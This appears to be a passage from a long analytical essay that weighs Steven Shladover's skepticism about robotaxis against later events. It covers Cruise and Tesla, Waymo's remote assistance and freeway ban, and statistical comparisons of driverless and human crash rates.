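In Göteborg, Shladover also gave a reason for the optimism he disputed. He wrote that the industry had a "fear of missing out" on the next big thing, and that each company exaggerated its claims to look like the leader. In his account, chief executives and marketers said things that did not match what their engineers were doing.

Cruise's forecasts fit this description. In July 2023, Vogt promised GM's investors "exponential growth", with service in up to 14 cities and annual revenue of $1 billion by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030, Axios reported. Three months later the company had no driverless service. The forecasts were plainly exaggerated, but that doesn't show why Cruise exaggerated. GM had invested about $10 billion in Cruise over a decade, and a company in that position has reason to promise large returns whether or not it fears its rivals.

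Shladover had not expected this from GM. In 2021, he named GM, Waymo, Ford and Aurora among the companies whose chief executives had begun to temper their optimism. He instead criticized Tesla and less mature start-ups, writing that they had "not yet realized how far they are from their goal". Tesla used cameras as its only sensors, lacked precise maps, and was trying to turn a driver-assistance system without the necessary backups into an automated driving system. To him, this approach appeared to rule out safe and reliable performance.

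Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025, with human safety monitors in the cars (Fortune, 2025). *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported that the service had logged 14 crashes by February 2026. That number alone does not show that better sensors would have prevented any of them, but the use of monitors supports Shladover's more modest point that Tesla had further to go than its publicity suggested.

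### Help from a distance

Shladover wrote in 2021 that nearly every developer of driverless cars expected to rely on remote staff, and that this had received too little public attention. The staff would mostly give the car advice, such as how to get around an obstacle, when to break a traffic rule or what a police officer's gesture meant. Some developers were also considering letting them drive the car remotely for part of a trip.

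The dependence became obvious on December 20, 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But some cars froze and caused traffic jams, and the company suspended service until the next day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts suspected the blackout had also disrupted the cellular network, cutting the cars off from help. If so, this was a larger version of Cruise's festival stoppage.

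Waymo promised to update its software. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Both criticisms are fair, because a single dark signal is a small problem for one car, but a blackout makes many cars request help when it is hardest to reach.

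Shladover's 2021 article explains why cars need remote staff but not what a car should do when nobody answers. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith addresses that question in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has spent four years pushing for the J3016 standard to set a minimum for the safe state that a car must reach when it cannot continue. He accepts that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits for advice, but distinguishes this from simply pausing.

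In February 2026, the argument in Washington was mostly about where remote staff were based. Waymo told a Senate committee that some of its remote staff worked in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey's office later found that no other major operator used overseas staff, and argued that the distance created safety and security risks. Waymo replied in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff advise the cars rather than control them. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that giving a car even one more input can make someone its driver, and that a Waymo may effectively drop to level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks for help.

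The newsletter Changing Lanes considers the use of remote assistance neither new nor scandalous. It is clearly not new, since Shladover had described it as nearly universal five years earlier. Where the staff are located matters less than how the car behaves without them, and the blackout had already exposed a weakness in that behavior.

### Ordinary hazards and rare ones

An incident is good evidence of premature deployment if the company should have expected the situation and could have prepared for it before expanding. By that standard, the interference with firefighters counts against Waymo as well as Cruise. According to The Frisc, a stopped Waymo on Julian Avenue, a narrow street, forced a fire department vehicle heading to a medical emergency to back up and go around the block, delaying it by four minutes. Waymo said in its defense that its cars meet emergency vehicles every 100 miles,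 which makes failures look rare as a proportion of encounters but also confirms that such encounters are common.

Waymo's freeway service is a clearer case. Waymo opened it to the public in November 2025 and stopped it in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and banned them starting November 11. To lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

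Waymo responded that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. But roadworks and police traffic control are ordinary events, and Shladover's 2018 list of hazards included officers directing traffic and police vehicles with flashing lights. Waymo had also had a warning six months earlier. Its corrections did not prevent a recurrence, although supporters of early deployment are often right that each mistake lets a company improve its whole fleet. To its credit, Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, not just in California, and being able to pull back like this is one advantage of expanding in stages.

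In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone at low speed, causing minor injuries. This collision is harder to judge. Small children were on Shladover's list too, so the hazard was foreseeable. But any service that drives enough miles near schools will eventually encounter a child in the road, and sometimes even an excellent driver cannot stop in time. The crash supports the charge of premature deployment only if a careful human would have avoided the child or hit the child at a lower speed.

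### City by city

In 2021, Shladover expected driverless ride-hailing to be available in some places during the decade, but he thought it "unlikely to reach a national scale soon". He wrote that, at the pace of that time, anything close to nationwide deployment would take decades. He thought interest had moved to freight, because highways are simpler than city streets and freight has no passengers to get impatient.

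Waymo has expanded one city at a time, much as Shladover expected. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. By August 2026 it was operating in about a dozen American cities (McDowell, 2026), and that month it opened its Houston service to everyone (Waymo, 2026). It has also expanded within cities. In Austin, the area open to riders grew from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026).

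The number of passengers has grown much faster than the number of cities. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. In March 2026 it gave nearly 500,000 a week, according to Cheeky Pint, a podcast that interviewed Waymo's co-chief executive. After Waymo paused freeway rides in November, it still gave more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

Shladover was right that automated ride-hailing would not be national by now, since service in a dozen cities leaves out most of the country. His estimate that it would take decades is less well supported, because he based it on the pace of 2021 and Waymo has since sped up. It added about twice as many cities in the two years after its Austin launch as in the previous four. He also underestimated how large a business a company could build within a few mapped cities.

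Waymo explains its progress much as Shladover does. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software said that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. The company had driven 200 million driverless miles by then, so its view is based on experience, but it also suits Waymo's interests, since newer rivals hope better AI will let them catch up.

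## How much evidence would show that a robotaxi is safe

Serious crashes are so rare that even 200 million driverless miles leave some questions open. In his 2018 Göteborg slides, Shladover calculated that American vehicles drove about 3.4 million hours for each fatal crash, or 390 years of nonstop driving. They drove 61,400 hours, or seven years, for each crash that injured someone.

### One miss in ten billion

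Shladover converted those hours into a success rate for recognizing objects. He estimated that a car on a moderately busy highway encounters one object a second, or about 12.2 billion objects in 3.4 million hours. If missing one of them causes a fatal crash, a car must recognize 99.99999999 percent of them to match human drivers. Dense city traffic, with ten objects a second, adds another nine to the figure. He wrote that 90 percent was considered very good for recognizing objects in a fairly complex environment.

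The multiplication is correct, but the contrast exaggerates the gap. A car sees the same object many times as it approaches. If each look succeeded 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, ten looks in a row would all fail only once in ten billion times, which is Shladover's target. Using several kinds of sensors, which Shladover considered essential, improves the odds further. Most misses are harmless because the object is outside the car's path or someone else gets out of the way. Even when a miss causes a crash, it usually kills nobody.

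However, the errors are not independent. Fog or a low sun can interfere with every attempt to recognize an object, and Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. A car can also recognize an object but predict its movement badly or brake too late. Shladover's figure therefore makes more sense as a limit on fatal errors of every kind than as a target for object recognition. That limit is the human crash rate in different units, and the difficulty is measuring a rate that low.

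### The limits of test driving

If a car has fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. A company whose cars have driven *N* miles without a fatal crash can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that their true rate is at most about 3/*N*.

Shladover put the rate for human drivers at one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are no worse than that, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 474 million with one. A hundred test cars driving at 25 mph day and night would take nearly 14 years to cover 300 million miles. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes over that distance, so they would fail the 300-million-mile test 95 percent of the time.

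The company would also keep changing its software during those years, and strictly speaking, the evidence would have to be collected again for each new version. Shladover asked what combination of closed tracks, public roads and simulation would be enough, and how anyone would validate the simulations, but he did not answer either question in his slides.

The distance is less of an obstacle for a large commercial service. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), so it can cover 300 million miles in less than a year and a half. But the public is already sharing the road with the cars by the time that evidence is available.

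### Miles between critical events

No company had driven that far without a driver in 2018, so researchers looked for substitutes, such as California's disengagement reports. From these, Shladover estimated that Waymo's test cars drove about 5,600 miles between "critical events" in 2017, a 9 percent improvement on 2016. On the same slide he put human drivers at about 2 million miles per injury crash and perhaps 300,000 per crash of any kind. The Waymo figure counts critical events rather than crashes, so the two aren't directly comparable, but someone reading quickly could conclude that Waymo's cars were fifty times as dangerous as people.

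The 5,600-mile figure is better evidence of how much Waymo's cars still relied on safety drivers than of how often they would crash. Shladover found Waymo's report ambiguous, but its method appeared to start with cases in which a safety driver had taken over. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if the software had continued. The result is a simulated estimate rather than a crash rate, and it depends on the simulation and on what counts as critical. Human drivers have close calls too, but nobody records them, so there is no equivalent human figure for comparison.

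The reports were also inconsistent because California did not define the requirement precisely enough, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024). Companies stopped reporting disengagements and mileage to the Department of Motor Vehicles once they moved from testing to commercial deployment, where they had to report only crashes.

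### The objections of 2023

In September 2023, Waymo and Cruise both said that their cars were safer than human drivers. Shladover told Scientific American that the public lacked the data to judge, because the companies did not share everything they collected and records of human driving covered only major collisions. Robotaxi failures often became known only when someone filmed them. According to the article, a fair comparison must account for how many miles each side drives and under what conditions, but such data did not exist.

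Shladover and Jiayu Joyce Chen, also at Berkeley, had already submitted the first version of their own comparison that August. California's Department of Motor Vehicles funded the work, which compared crashes on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
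| Automated test cars with safety drivers, several companies | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's small advantage over Uber's drivers could be due to chance. It had only 14 crashes, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles. Cruise's result is harder to dismiss, because it had four times as many crashes per mile as Waymo, and federal rules required both companies to report even minor ones. Chen and Shladover nevertheless considered the sample too small to draw a conclusion about either company. They were encouraged that a smaller share of the automated cars' crashes caused injuries.

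The crash rate for human drivers was even less certain. Uber's drivers may not report every scrape. Cruise had claimed that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. It based this on a University of Michigan study that estimated one crash per 15,414 miles for human drivers in San Francisco, or 65 per million miles, which is about four times the rate in Uber's records. Chen and Shladover suspected that the study had counted some crashes twice. Cruise's cars crashed slightly less often than human drivers if the Michigan estimate is right, but about four times as often if Uber's records are right.

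They also complained that Uber, Lyft, Waymo and Cruise had asked the Public Utilities Commission to redact most of the data they gave it, and that the commission had agreed.

### Waymo's record since then

Waymo now publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which anyone can download and check. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

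Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, since federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of them are not reported to police. It does not adjust the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

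Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the total miles people drive, and comparing that rate with one company's fleet, would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
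| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The gap is too large to be luck. The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 percent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

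Academic journals have published earlier versions of this analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, summarizes the first, in which Kusano and colleagues found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was with recent car models with driver assistance. Waymo researchers took part in all these studies, so an outside count is especially valuable.

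### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organization, supported such a count. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported to federal regulators. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. They judged 78 percent of the 736 usable cases too minor for a police call. This directly addresses Shladover's complaint that records of human drivers' crashes leave out small collisions, though the judgments are necessarily subjective.

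On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same regions, and their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often, while other drivers ran into them 40 percent less often.

The result was much weaker in San Francisco, where Waymo's rate was 35 percent lower. Teoh and colleagues probably understated Waymo's advantage there by comparing its cars, which drove mostly within the city, with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method produces a higher benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' study. Geography and the correction for unreported crashes explain some of this fivefold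 difference, but its size shows how much the comparison depends on the benchmark.

Waymo's current injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, about half the lower of those two human figures. In this rough comparison, Waymo's advantage shrinks from 90 percent to about 47 percent, but it remains even against a benchmark unfavorable to Waymo.

### Which objections remain

Shladover's first objection is now much weaker for Waymo on surface streets. Researchers have Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and the several methods they have used all show that its cars crash less than human drivers. But Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. No national rule requires companies to do so, and others publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for Tesla or Zoox. Companies also redact parts of nearly all the crash descriptions they file. IIHS president David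 Harkey said Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and IIHS called for better federal monitoring.

The problem of minor human collisions is also largely solved, because researchers can focus on injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims. Matching the driving conditions is harder. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the available data on human mileage is an annual average. It isn't clear whether this favors robotaxis or human drivers. Chen and Shladover thought night driving gave robotaxis an advantage because there would be fewer other road users, whereas Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night.

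Freeways are a larger gap in Waymo's comparison, which excludes them because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Its excellent averages therefore don't reflect the construction-zone failures that led California to ban Waymo from freeways.

Critics have raised other problems:

- Many of Waymo's cars travel empty. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, show a similar reduction.
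- The figures omit crashes in which a Waymo confuses other drivers but touches nobody. Boing Boing (2025) quotes an investigation by the broadcaster Arizona's Family that found at least one. Waymo leaves them out because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that make no contact, which is consistent but means that neither side's count is complete.
- The figures combine old and new software. Notes for a podcast, Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), report criticism that Waymo relies on outdated configurations. Waymo concedes that it combines releases, because smaller samples would be less conclusive. The same notes report that Waymo excludes crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, which is wrong, since it lists both.

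A crash rate also excludes harm that involves no collision. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Yarin and Anand, two former safety managers at Lyft, point to blocked ambulances and to riders who pass out or cannot leave the car. They accept that robotaxis crash less, but argue that human drivers also looked after passengers and that companies have not replaced that care.

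### Fatal crashes

Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted no fatal crashes for Waymo in 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or one every 45 million miles. This interval is shorter than Shladover's 100 million partly because each crash counts once for every vehicle involved. At the human rate, Waymo would have averaged about one fatal crash over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

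More miles have strengthened the evidence, but not enough to settle whether robotaxis are safe. At the same rate as before, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a blog post by the law firm Reyes Law, counts three involving Waymo vehicles. It is a weak source, but even if all three fell within those miles, drivers no safer than average would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. The calculation also doesn't account for fault. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after those miles were driven, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo.

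Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they rely on the kind of simulation that Shladover wanted someone to validate. The large reduction in serious injuries is stronger evidence that deaths will fall too, though it does not measure deaths.

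### How safe is safe enough

Even with a perfect count, people would still have to decide what level of risk to accept. In his 2021 Scientific American article, Shladover wrote that developers were "not close to reaching a consensus" on how to assure safety. He thought society first had to decide "how safe is safe enough" and agree on measures of safety that regulators and the public could understand.

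The usual standard, the average human driver, is a loose one. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". The standard also varies by country. Shladover noted that Swedish drivers go about twice as long between serious crashes as Americans, so a robotaxi could match American drivers and still fall well short of Swedish ones.

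Others worry more about setting the standard too high. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose models suggest that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is good if the cars are safer from the start, but nobody could show that in advance when Shladover first raised the problem.

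Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash statistics, to decide before deployment whether a new release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risks are reasonable. Waymo sets the acceptance criteria itself, and the crash record can show whether they were strict enough only after the cars are on the road.
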